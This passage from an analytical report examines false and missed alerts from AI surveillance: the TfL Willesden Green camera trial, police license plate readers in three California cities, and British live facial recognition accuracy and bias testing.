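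Twenty-five supervisors and managers used the dashboard. Some relied on it every shift. Others rarely worked at Willesden Green and forgot their passwords or how the system worked, and a small group did not want to use it at all. Acknowledgments declined in the later months. TfL has redacted part of its explanation, but it stresses how much one manager did to encourage colleagues on site, and enthusiasm that depends on one person is hard to reproduce across a network. TfL lists that manager, a member of the steering group, at another station.

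The acknowledgment rate also varied by type of alert. Staff acknowledged 63% of crime and antisocial behavior alerts, most of which concerned bicycles and scooters, but only 36% of safeguarding alerts. The lower rate doesn't prove that staff ignored people in danger, because a supervisor might have looked at the platform and made an announcement without touching the dashboard, or seen that the person had already boarded a train. TfL's figures don't distinguish these cases from alerts that nobody saw.

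Automatic acknowledgment made the statistics even harder to interpret. Members of the revenue team were supposed to review fare evasion alerts, but on some days there were more than 300, and TfL judged the detections accurate enough to acknowledge automatically without review. Some supervisors had been acknowledging the alerts sent to them hours or even days later, which raised the average response time, so TfL then had the system acknowledge any alert that had gone unanswered for an hour.

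Suppose that supervisors answer six of ten alerts after two minutes and the other four after ten hours. The average response time is about four hours. If the system automatically acknowledges alerts after an hour, the average falls to 25 minutes, or to two minutes if the calculation excludes the automatic responses, even though supervisors respond no faster. Closing old alerts is reasonable, since a day-old warning about someone on the platform edge is useless, but the system should record expired alerts as unanswered.

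TfL recommended that any later installation make the system an essential part of supervisors' equipment and ensure that they acknowledge every alert. This would make the log more complete, but it could also encourage supervisors to clear alerts without looking at them, particularly if the system still sends alerts about paper cups.

### From blurred faces to repeat fare evaders

Detecting fare evasion was among the original 11 uses, but only to collect statistics. TfL and the unions had agreed not to send fare evasion alerts to station staff, for fear that confronting passengers would lead to violence. Towards the end of the first six months, with the system detecting large numbers of evaders, TfL extended the trial for another six months and gave it the new aim of identifying repeat evaders and helping to prosecute them.

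The new aim required TfL to undo some of the original protections. Its additional requirements included unblurred faces, links between incidents involving the same person, and storage of repeat offenders' images for longer than 14 days. The steering group endorsed the extension, and TfL updated its data protection assessment, which sets out the project's privacy risks. The assessment's glossary defines "function creep" as the gradual widening of a technology's use beyond its original purpose, and advises staff to review the assessment when this happens.

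TfL did review it, but the result was inconsistent. The updated assessment states that fare evasion images will not be blurred, yet the privacy team's sign-off, dated August 2023, gives blurring as one of two reasons for considering the risk to individuals low. The assessment also keeps the 14-day limit on images, although some must be held for longer. The reviewers seem to have approved the new purpose partly because of safeguards designed for the original purpose.

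The software still did not match faces, so staff had to work out which incidents involved the same person. First, a member of staff at the gates recognized a repeat evader and filed a report. A revenue inspector then searched the system for a matching alert and sent the pictures to that colleague to confirm they showed the right person. Finally, the inspector linked the person's incidents, looked for a regular time of travel and sent a team to wait at the station.

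No case got that far. Gate staff supported the plan when TfL briefed them but filed only a handful of reports, too few to build a case against anyone. The gates were sometimes open because too few staff were available. Design work and briefings also took up much of the six months, and the privacy sign-off came only weeks before the trial ended.

By then the monitor had recorded thousands of apparent offenses, but prosecutions rested on witness statements from staff. The assessment specified that an alert would not determine whether anyone had committed an offense. This protected passengers from being prosecuted because of a software error, but it also meant that automatic detections could not make up for the missing reports.

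### After the trial

*AI is being used to catch fare-dodgers on the London Underground* (Lawrence, 2023) reported in December 2023 that TfL planned to introduce the technology at more stations. A TfL spokesperson told O'Malley, however, that it was considering the design of a second phase and had made no other decisions about expansion, and that any wider use would depend on full consultation.

The later trials on record focus on the tracks and the platform edge. Vickers reported in *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025) that the operator of the Docklands Light Railway was testing a system at Custom House station that detected objects on the rails, including people, while ignoring trains. The Mayor of London promised further platform safety trials that year. The plans emerged a day after investigators revealed that four Jubilee line trains had run over a man who died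 on the Underground, according to BBC News' *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety*.

*Platform Train Interface (PTI) Safety Detection System* (TfL, August 2025) announced a planned contract with Bosch for the Piccadilly line, worth £360,000 before tax. The system would combine video analysis with ultrasonic sensors to detect falls and obstructions at the platform edge. TfL planned to start with a shadow trial, in which the system runs but staff do not act on its output. A live trial would follow only if the shadow trial succeeded, and a break clause would let TfL stop between the two.

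By July 2026, the plan had become even more cautious. TfL's *Platform Train Interface Trial* (2026) describes laboratory testing followed by a shadow trial at one station, and mentions no live phase. TfL had ruled out face matching at Willesden Green, but in *British Transport Police trialling live facial recognition at Transport for London stations* (2026) it announced that it was supporting a separate police trial of the technology.

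## License plate alerts in Roseville, Los Angeles and Oakland

A license plate alert is easier to check than most of the alerts at Willesden Green, because the plate in the photograph can be compared with the one on the list. Police or inspectors in three California cities have published figures on license plate alerts, and each city had a different main problem. In Roseville, most alerts came from misread plates. In the errors documented in Los Angeles, the plates were read correctly but the cars turned out not to be stolen. Oakland's cameras matched so many plates that the police switched off notifications about stolen cars.

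### From photograph to hotlist

A plate reader converts the plate in each photograph into text and checks that text against the hotlist. The system stores the text with the time and place even if there is no match, and police can search for it later.

A hotlist usually combines several lists with different rules. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes three databases behind the department's automated license plate reader (ALPR) alerts. Entries in the state justice department's database stay there until the vehicle is found and the agency that listed it removes the plate. The county sheriff's entries don't expire automatically, while the LAPD's own manual entries expire after three days. A short limit clears out old entries, but it also drops cars that are still wanted unless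 someone renews their entries.

Copying the lists adds more delay. Oakland's policy requires downloading the general lists at least once a day and warns that the originals may change more often. If an owner gets a stolen car back in the morning, it could still trigger an alert that afternoon.

### Three ways to reach the wrong car

| Error | Example | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The software misreads the plate | It reads a 9 as an 8, and the result matches a listed plate | Compare the photograph with the listed plate |
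| The hotlist entry is outdated or wrong | A recovered car is still listed as stolen | Ask the agency that made the entry |
| Police draw the wrong conclusion from a correct record | The camera recorded the car correctly, but it was not the one used in the crime | Check the time, the place and other evidence |

A misread can also make the software miss a stolen car, because it searches the hotlist for the wrong plate text and probably finds nothing.

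Sometimes two errors combine to produce a false alert. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a car journalist for days before detaining him and his wife in a store parking lot. The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal advocacy group that collects such cases, attributes this one to a misread. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the journalist's account, which shows that the hotlist was wrong too. The wanted New Jersey plate was 34 03 DTM, and the journalist's was 34 10 DTM. Police had entered the wanted plate as 34 DTM. The software from Flock Safety, which supplied the cameras, also ignored the small digits in the middle of his plate, so the two shortened versions matched. If either the entry or the read had been complete, there would have been no alert. An officer comparing the photograph with the hotlist might not have noticed the mistake, because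 the hotlist also left out the middle digits.

The Institute for Justice also reports that police pulled over another car journalist, Tim Esterdahl, in Scotts Bluff, Nebraska, in the same month, after the plate on a Range Rover test vehicle was misread.

In other cases, the camera made no mistake. Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the arrest of Hugo Parra in San Diego. After an attempted carjacking at gunpoint, police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo without even a partial plate number. Parra had been riding in a friend's car that roughly fitted the description, and he spent a month in jail. The lawsuit alleges that officers should have known from the time on the camera's image that they had the wrong car. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* mentions a woman who spent 13 days in jail because she drove a black Dodge Durango, the kind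 of car police had searched for in Flock's system after a fatal hit-and-run. Neither arrest depended on a plate match, so better plate reading would not have prevented either one.

Lawyers and journalists gathered these cases one at a time. The cases show that each kind of error has led to wrongful stops or arrests, but not how often.

### Roseville: 1,011 misreads in 1,427 alerts

Roseville is one of the few cities that have published how many of their alerts were misreads. Of 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles in 2023 and 2024, the Roseville Police Department found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct matches. It reports that no misread led to a stop or an arrest.

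The department attributes this to a series of checks:

1. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate.
2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it is still wanted.
3. If the plate appears to match, officers search the area where the camera saw the vehicle.
4. An officer who finds it compares the physical plate with the listed one.
5. The officer reads the plate number to the dispatcher for confirmation.
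6. Officers may make an enforcement stop only once the department has confirmed that there is still an active criminal violation.

The first step should catch most misreads, and the second is meant to catch outdated entries. According to TechSpot, California does not require this verification. Verification was practical in Roseville because 1,427 alerts over two years is about two a day, and a dispatcher can dismiss an obvious misread in seconds.

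The department itself reported no wrongful stops, and that finding covers only misreads. It doesn't report whether any of the 416 correct matches involved outdated entries, or how many led to an arrest. It describes one confirmed alert that led officers to a person outside a business who had just stolen merchandise there. It also says the cameras, through alerts and searches together, helped locate suspects in attempted homicides, armed robberies and burglaries.

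Carscoops (2026) reports that Flock blamed the misreads on Roseville's older hardware and on rear-facing cameras mounted higher and farther away. The city had chosen to photograph only the backs of vehicles to avoid recording drivers' faces, so a privacy protection may have made the cameras less accurate. If Flock is right, replacing cameras or moving them closer should reduce their share of misreads, which the city could check from the same records.

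The department concedes that a 71% misread rate "may be concerning" but stresses that it applies to automated alerts, not manual searches. It has kept the cameras and says it is working with Flock to improve them. The distinction is partly fair, because an investigator who starts with a search can look through the photographs. But searches by plate number use the same text as the alerts, so a search for the correct number may miss a car whose plate was misread.

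The misread rate also doesn't measure how many wanted cars got past the cameras. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that Roseville's cameras failed to alert police to some vehicles linked to crimes, but there is no published miss rate. In October 2026, a group called Deflock Roseville held a public forum about the cameras, and CBS News described the forum as focused on privacy.

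### How accurate reads can produce mostly wrong alerts

Jalopnik's headline says that Roseville's cameras get plates right only 29% of the time, while Flock has at various times claimed 93% to 99% accuracy. The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Flock's figure is presumably the share of all plates that its software reads correctly. Roseville's 29% is the share of alerts that were correct (alert precision). Nearly all correct reads are of cars that nobody is looking for, so they produce no alert and don't count towards precision.

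As an example with invented numbers, suppose a city's cameras make 10 million plate reads and misread 5% of them, or 500,000. If one in 5,000 misreads happens to match a plate on the hotlist, there are 100 false alerts. If wanted cars pass the cameras 40 times and the software reads 95% of their plates correctly, there are 38 true alerts. Precision is then 38 out of 138, or about 28%, even though 95% of reads are correct.

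With the other inputs unchanged, the range of accuracy that Flock has claimed makes a large difference:

| Reads that are correct | False alerts | True alerts | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 140 | 37 | 21% |
| 95% | 100 | 38 | 28% |
| 99% | 20 | 40 | 66% |

Raising read accuracy from 93% to 99% barely changes the number of wanted cars detected but removes six of every seven false alerts. A buyer should therefore ask for the misread rate at its own camera positions, because a system that is "over 90% accurate" could produce mostly false alerts or mostly true ones. We can't work out the misread rate from Roseville's 71% alone. We would also need the total number of reads and how often a misread happened to match the list.

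A longer hotlist also produces more false alerts, because a misread can match any plate on it by accident. Doubling the list with plates that never come near the city would roughly double the false alerts without adding any true ones. Outdated entries therefore add false alerts even when the cars they refer to are far away.

The example also treats misreads as independent, but the same cars pass the same cameras every day. TechSpot reports that a Roseville police supervisor joked about having memorized one driver's plate because the cameras had misread it at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8. A few local cars whose plates resemble listed ones could account for many of a city's false alerts.

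Police could suppress alerts from a known recurring misread, but then they might miss the wanted car if it appeared. A better filter might compare the vehicle's make and color, which Flock's software also estimates, with those on the list. This would remove many accidental matches, but also alerts for stolen plates that thieves have put on other cars, so a mismatch should probably lower an alert's priority rather than delete it.

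Independent testing of the software would help, but in March 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union named Flock as a company that refused to allow independent review of its product, according to the surveillance trade publication IPVM.

### Los Angeles: correct reads of cars that weren't stolen

The LAPD used plate readers from three companies. Axon cameras inside about 1,500 patrol cars came with the existing dashboard video system. Motorola supplied cameras on the roofs of 140 cars and on poles and trailers, and Flock supplied 138 pole cameras. In August and September 2025, the department's cameras read plates 210,568,103 times, about 3.5 million a day.

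The Inspector General tried to find out what happened after the alerts in those two months but could do so only for the Axon cameras. Axon's software lets officers choose an outcome from a menu, while Motorola's roof-mounted system does not record what officers did. The review contains no outcomes for pole cameras, including Flock's.

The Axon data contained about 50,180 alerts but only 5,911 different plates, partly because several patrol cars at the same scene can each read the same plate and raise their own alerts. The total averages roughly one alert per patrol car every two days.

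| Outcome in the Axon data | Number |
|---|---|
| Plate match confirmed, but no action taken or no outcome chosen | 4,575 |
| Plate match confirmed, but the recorded action was inaccurate | 1,182 |
| Plate match confirmed, but the vehicle was not stolen | 161 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered without incident | 337 |
| Stolen plates found on vehicles not reported stolen | 24 |
| Stops leading to arrests | 68 (74 arrests) |
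| Vehicle pursuits | 9 |

These categories overlap, since the first three alone add up to 5,918, seven more than the number of plates. The Inspector General warns that the data is not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. The arrest figures are probably the most reliable because the reviewers checked them against body-camera video and reports.

The 4,575 cases with no action are especially easy to misinterpret. The software recorded "no action taken" by default if an officer chose nothing from the menu. Other officers may have been busy with another incident or unable to turn around safely. So we can't conclude that police had no interest in 77% of the plates, or that officers ignored them.

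In the 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the list, but a later investigation found that the vehicle had not been stolen. The alerts were correct matches to wrong information on the list. For example, the Inspector General says a plate may stay on the list after the owner has recovered the car. The LAPD, quoted by 404 Media, said such cases generally result from delays outside its control, such as when another jurisdiction or the owner is slow to clear the record.

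Officers can also mark an alert as a misread, but the Inspector General did not publish how many they marked, so we can't compare the precision of Los Angeles's alerts with Roseville's. We also can't combine Los Angeles's 161 with Roseville's 1,011 into a general error rate, because Los Angeles counted errors in the list and Roseville counted errors by the cameras.

Outdated entries led to about one alert on a car that wasn't stolen for every two stolen cars recovered (161 alerts and 337 vehicles). This ratio is rough because it compares alerts with vehicles. It is still more relevant to the danger of acting on an alert than the 161 alerts' share of the 5,911 plates, which is about 3%.

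404 Media and TechSpot both reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people, but the Inspector General did not report how many of the 161 cases involved a stop. An officer might have checked the records first and found that the car wasn't stolen. Some cases probably did end in stops, since the review warns of inconvenience to owners and wrongful detentions. All of the outcomes came from Axon's in-car cameras. *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*, in Biometric Update, notes only that the program used several vendors and cautions against blaming Flock alone for the 161.

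A stop based on an outdated entry can be dangerous. An alert doesn't immediately show why a plate is on the list, so officers have to look that up on their car's computer. In 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, officers used "high-risk" tactics, which typically means drawing their guns, taking cover behind their car and ordering the occupants out. The owner of a recovered car that is still on the list could face the same treatment. Department policy requires officers to "attempt to verify" an alert before a stop, which is weaker than Roseville's rule that officers must first confirm an active violation.

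The Inspector General recommended that the department:

- suspend new cameras and contracts pending public input and a broader reassessment, and have the police commission approve formal agreements with all vendors
- audit access to the data every year and make clear that misuse may lead to discipline
- adopt a standard way of recording stops that begin with an alert.

Better records would let the next reviewer count wrongful stops, but none of these measures directly removes outdated plates from the hotlist.

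The LAPD let its agreement with Flock expire in July 2026 and suspended use of the company's 138 cameras. According to Biometric Update, the department wanted to address civil liberties concerns and get clearer terms on privacy, data ownership, security and access by outside agencies. Flock called the suspension a pause and hoped to restore the partnership. The decision does not fix the problem behind the 161 alerts, because those alerts came from another company's cameras and from records that Flock does not control.

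### Oakland: a million matches and too few officers

Oakland has 290 Flock cameras. The police department's report for 2025, included in the city's June *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026), lists 638,747,333 plate reads and 1,099,837 "hotlist alerts". That is about 3,000 alerts a day, compared with two in Roseville.

| Reason for the match | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stolen plate | 620,331 |
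| Stolen vehicle | 33,235 |
| Felony vehicle | 3,779 |
| Oakland police's own lists | 111,587 |
| Other agencies' own lists | 330,905 |

(One passage in the report gives different figures for felony vehicles and other agencies' lists, apparently because of typing errors. The figures here add up exactly to the department's total.)

Police have turned off notifications for the first two categories, which make up 59% of the total. The department says it cannot respond to so many given its staffing and the volume of emergency calls. So most of the million "alerts" were matches that the computer logged without notifying an Oakland officer. Flock was developing a way to turn these notifications on only when fewer calls were coming in, but the feature did not exist when the department wrote its report.

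Deactivating the stolen-car alerts was understandable, but Oakland's officers get no notification when a stolen car passes a camera unless the car is also on another list. For cars on no other list, the real-time system's recall is effectively zero, however accurate the software is. Investigators can still search for these cars afterwards.

The number of matches overstates the number of vehicles involved. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* cites a critic, Bryan Culbertson, who argued that only around 3,000 vehicles had been stolen and that each had set off many alerts. On that figure, the 33,235 stolen-vehicle matches would average about 11 per car. If officers received one continually updated alert per car, they would get about eight new alerts a day instead of 91. The real number would be higher because the list includes cars stolen outside Oakland,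 but it might still be manageable. Grouping alerts this way would help less with stolen plates if the 620,331 matches involved many different plates, and the department hasn't said how many plates were involved.

The department also does not report how many matches were misreads or outdated entries. Oakland could check a few hundred randomly chosen stolen-plate matches against their photographs to find out whether the main problem is cameras misreading plates, which would require better cameras, or more real cases than it can handle, which would require more staff or stricter priorities.

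Police still act on felony-vehicle alerts, which numbered only about ten a day. Officers share them by radio or email so that others can check the area, sometimes with help from plainclothes officers or a helicopter. In one case, a helicopter crew received an alert about a car linked to a robbery, spotted it from the air and coordinated with ground units. The driver fled but was arrested in a neighboring city. In another case, an alert led officers to a car wanted over a shooting in Berkeley, and they found three guns and arrested two people.

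The department credits the cameras with 162 arrests in 2025, including 22 for carjacking and 19 for murder or manslaughter, and with the recovery of 174 vehicles and 51 guns. Its breakdown by offense lists only 25 vehicles and 50 guns. The other vehicles may be the more than 140 that police located with the cameras and seized over "sideshows" (illegal gatherings for car stunts), but the department does not explain the difference in its report.

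These results combine alerts with searches and come from 425 "success stories" that officers logged. Nobody compared them with similar cases in which police had no camera data, so we don't know how many of the arrests would have happened anyway. Still, an arrest for murder may be worth a great many ignored matches. The system cost about $900,000 to $1.2 million a year, and only four of the arrests were for vehicle theft, so the case for keeping it rests mostly on serious crimes and investigations.

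The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission voted 5–0 in June 2026 to send the report to the city council with a finding that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were protected. According to the draft minutes, commissioners discussed search procedures and the use of plate data against illegal dumping. The deactivated stolen-car alerts do not appear in the minutes.

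## Live facial recognition by British police

British police report far fewer false alerts from faces than Roseville did from license plates. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) counted ten false alerts in a year when its cameras scanned more than three million faces. The force usually works from a van that carries the cameras and computers, and nearby officers decide whether to stop anyone the software flags. The early trials went much worse, but how much worse depends on whether one divides the false alerts by all alerts or by all faces scanned.

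### Eight in 42, or one in 1,000

The Met ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. The trials targeted people wanted by the police, not volunteers, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*. The Met commissioned an independent review from Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed six of the trials and published their findings in 2019 through the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project. They judged only eight of the software's 42 matches correct with "absolute confidence", according to Good Morning America's *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*.

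The widely reported error rate of 81% counts as wrong every match the researchers could not confirm. The Met attacked the findings (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). The force preferred to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. On that measure, earlier versions of the software averaged about one false alert per 1,000 faces over four deployments (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

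Both figures can be right. Suppose the cameras scanned 34,000 faces and raised 34 false alerts and eight correct ones. The software would have wrongly flagged one person in 1,000, and 81% of its alerts would have been false. The first figure is a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, but an officer about to stop someone would want the second, which is the chance that the alert is wrong.

The same dispute arose in Western Australia in November 2026. Police there reported nine incorrect alerts in 1,380,882 scans, an error rate of 0.00065%, and Civil Liberties Australia objected to how they calculated it, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian. The police also listed 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and ten people located for welfare checks. If each of these 278 outcomes came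 from a separate correct alert, about 3% of all alerts were false. That is thousands of times higher than the police figure, but far lower than the rate in the Met's early trials.

### List, threshold and crowd

Three things determine how many false alerts to expect. When false matches are rare, the number is roughly:

False alerts = people passing × images on the watchlist × chance that one comparison falsely matches

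The threshold controls the chance that a single comparison produces a false alert. In Mansfield's test, that chance was about one in 59 million at the software's default threshold. Comparing a busy day's crowd of 30,000 people with a list of 10,000 images takes 300 million comparisons, enough for about five false alerts. For the same crowd, a list of 1,000 images would produce about one false alert every two days.

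As with a license plate hotlist, a longer watchlist can lower precision. A bigger crowd affects precision less, because it should produce more correct alerts as well as more false ones.

### A test with known faces in the crowd

Mansfield's figures come from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. In July and August 2022, NPL sent 405 volunteers, most hired through agencies for acting extras, into the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. They walked past the cameras repeatedly, and a barcode scan after each walk recorded who had passed and when. The scans logged about 4,000 occasions when the software should have been able to recognize a known person.

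NPL kept the volunteers off the live watchlist to avoid disrupting the police operation. It saved the video and later replayed it against a list containing the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody pictures. It then removed the volunteers' photographs and replayed the video again, so any match to a volunteer had to be wrong. The list was about 20 times longer than any the police had used, because a list of normal length would have produced too few false matches to study.

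| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate, 178,000 images | False alerts to expect per 30,000 people, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | none seen | about 1 or fewer |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | about 1 |
| 0.60 (default) | 85% | 0.25% | 4 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 8 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 20 |

The minimum image quality for comparing faces also affects accuracy. When NPL relaxed this requirement, recall at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89% and the false-positive rate rose from 0.25% to 0.30%. Mansfield uses the 89% as the headline result.

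This design is stronger than counting alerts because the testers knew who had walked past and could count the misses. They discarded matches involving ordinary passers-by because they could not tell which were correct. The tests also exposed the system to real conditions. In Cardiff, the cameras failed in 33-degree heat, and recall dropped with the hastily installed replacement until NPL adjusted the settings. A test on still photographs would not have revealed such problems. When NPL searched with still photographs, the same software put the right person first every time.

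However, the 89% figure is probably optimistic for wanted people. NPL had photographed the volunteers in good, even light and asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. All five days were bright and sunny. Police may have only an old picture of a suspect, and the suspect has good reason to look away from the camera.

### Differences by sex, ethnicity and height

At the default threshold, recall was 90% for men and 87% for women. It was 91% for Asian volunteers, 89% for White volunteers and 86% for Black volunteers. Recall was lowest for Black women, at 83%. None of these differences was statistically significant at the 0.05 level, although the one for Black women came close (p = 0.051).

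Crowding had a clearer effect. On the busiest day, the software recognized 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people hid them from the camera. A force that tests its system in a quiet street could therefore overestimate the system's recall in a busy one, particularly for teenagers.

False matches were distributed much less evenly at low thresholds. At 0.56, 33 volunteers had at least one: 22 Black, eight Asian and three White, even though White volunteers made 45% of the walks. At 0.60, with the relaxed settings, seven people had false matches: four Asian, three Black and none White. Mansfield calls the system equitable at 0.60 and above because the differences there were not statistically significant, but seven people are too few to show that the groups fare equally. There is stronger evidence that raising the threshold reduces the number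 of people wrongly flagged in each group.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's system raised 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, Parliament's research office. That is a precision of 99.5%. The alerts led to 962 arrests. *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, a later release from the force, puts false alerts at 12 for "last year" and total arrests at more than 2,100.

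Other deployments have produced similarly few false alerts, but their arrest rates vary.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 3 |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | almost 500,000 | 1 | over 170 | about 3 |
| Essex Police, after resuming in April 2026 | 353,000 | 0 | 57 | 1.6 |
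| Western Australia Police, five months of 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 | 0.9 |
| British Transport Police, to September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Croydon arrest figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The figures for scans and the false alert in Croydon come from Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The Essex figures come from a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

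The Met counted ten false alerts in three million faces, fewer than the NPL test would suggest. At the default threshold and with a list of 10,000 images, NPL's rate of about one in 6,000 would produce about 500. A threshold of 0.64 would fit the Met's results better, but POST gives the threshold as 0.6. Newer software or shorter lists could explain part of the gap. So could differences in counting, because cameras can scan one person several times, and police record an alert as false only if someone discovers the error.

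Eight of the ten people the Met wrongly flagged were Black. The force said this was "based on a very small sample size" and that no imbalance was statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten cases are enough for a rough check of that claim. If the alerts were independent, eight in ten would be significant at the usual level unless at least about 44% of the people scanned were Black. That share depends on where the Met parked its vans. A watchlist with a high share of Black people could also contribute to the imbalance, since a face is more likely to be confused with similar ones.

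According to the headline, none of the ten people was arrested, but a false alert can still lead to a police stop. The police commissioner in Western Australia said all nine false alerts there led to an interaction with officers.

### Why false alerts can be so rare

Face matching is a narrower task than the one at Willesden Green. The software only has to determine whether two pictures show the same person, and an officer can check the result by looking at both. At Willesden Green, the software had to determine whether someone on a bench was a cause for concern, which depends on circumstances the cameras didn't show. The police also control much of the setting. They choose the street and the time, position the cameras so that faces are large enough, and can leave poor photographs off the watchlist.

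The high threshold matters at least as much. Policing Insight reports that the 16 leading algorithms in NIST's face recognition tests miss fewer than 1% of people at a false positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the three million faces the Met scanned would have produced 9,000 false alerts. The Met's reported rate is about a thousand times lower, so we can't use NIST's miss rate to estimate how many people the Met misses.

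Official guidance also allows a much worse result than the Met's. It suggests a false-positive rate below one in 1,000 in most circumstances, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). A force that scanned three million faces and only just met that standard could raise nearly 3,000 false alerts. If it also raised 2,067 correct alerts, as the Met did, more than half of its alerts would be false.

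### Half a million faces at railway stations

British Transport Police (BTP), which polices the railways, began its own pilot at London stations in 2026. By June, it had scanned over 330,000 faces, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the number of scans had passed 500,000 by September, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

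This result is slightly better than the Met's in errors per face but the worst possible in alert precision, because the only alert was wrong. With a single alert, neither figure is much evidence of how well the software works.

BTP's lack of correct alerts is more informative. At the Met's rate of about one per 1,450 faces, BTP would have had around 340. If the software caught even half of the people on the watchlist who passed the cameras, as a live test in Essex found, the chance of it missing five in a row would be only about 3%. So either very few wanted people walked by, or recall was much worse than in Essex. BTP could find out which with a Blue Watchlist of its own staff.

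Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance cameras, pointed to the choice of location, the time of day, the make-up of the watchlist and how likely particular people were to be there. Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a Russian newspaper article based on The Guardian's reporting, quotes him and reports that 18 deployments cost £320,786, or nearly £18,000 each.

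BTP nevertheless expanded the pilot to the Underground, starting at Victoria on August 11, and extended it until November. The force said this would show how the technology performs in a different transport environment, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). That is reasonable to test, but more deployments without known faces in the crowd could leave the same uncertainty.

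### Why Essex Police paused

Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition over a finding of bias. It had used Corsight's software regularly since August 2024, and had commissioned tests from the University of Cambridge and NPL. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), it paused deployments after receiving the Cambridge results, to investigate and wait for NPL's. The last deployment before the pause was on August 26, 2025.

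The two tests measured very different recall at the same threshold, 55 on Corsight's scale. The Cambridge researchers, who used paid actors, found that the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. NPL reported 89%. NPL had replayed its 2022 footage from London and Cardiff, which made the comparison with the earlier software fair but did not test the cameras and streets in Essex. Cambridge's figure is probably the better guide to how many wanted people the Essex system misses.

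The Cambridge study found that the system was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than people from other ethnic groups. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, wrote that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people, which could suggest that the problem was false alerts. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, explained to Computer Weekly that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be caught if they are Black. Enforcement therefore falls unevenly even when the alerts are correct.

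NPL also found higher recall for Black men (94%) than for White men (86%), but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In its earlier test of other software, Black women had the lowest recall. A force therefore can't assume that one product's pattern of errors will apply to another. Essex Police made a similar mistake before the pause, when it promised to set the threshold at "0.6 or above" to be fair to all groups. As Big Brother Watch pointed out, that figure came from NPL's test of the software the Met uses.

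Essex Police overstates the results when it says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate misidentification. Four of the six false identifications in the Cambridge test involved Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. The researchers called this "suggestive rather than conclusive". The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) found clearer evidence at threshold 50. With a watchlist of 18,000 images, it expected about one Black woman in 375 to set off a false alert, and it judged the system not equitable at that setting. At 55, the threshold Essex Police now uses, only three of NPL's volunteers had false matches, too few to show a significant difference.

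The force resumed deployments in April 2026. It said that Corsight had made improvements, that it had found no disparity in its own records of what happened after alerts, and that it would keep monitoring results. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, had advised against setting the threshold above 55 because of the risk of missing dangerous offenders. He said that lowering it to 51 would gain 1.7% in identifications, but that this was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms.

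Those percentages apply to different groups of people. The 0.23% appears to come from NPL's list of 180,000 images, so for a list of 18,000 it would be about 0.023%. If 10,000 people walked past, ten of them on that list, the lower threshold would add an average of about two false alerts and less than 0.2 correct ones. Lowering the threshold might be worthwhile with a much shorter list or many more wanted people in the crowd.

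Police have sometimes resisted stricter settings. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep a biased system for searching custody photographs after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Those searches don't involve live cameras, but a force under pressure to make more arrests could have the same reason to lower the threshold for a live match.

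### Longer lists and arrests per scan

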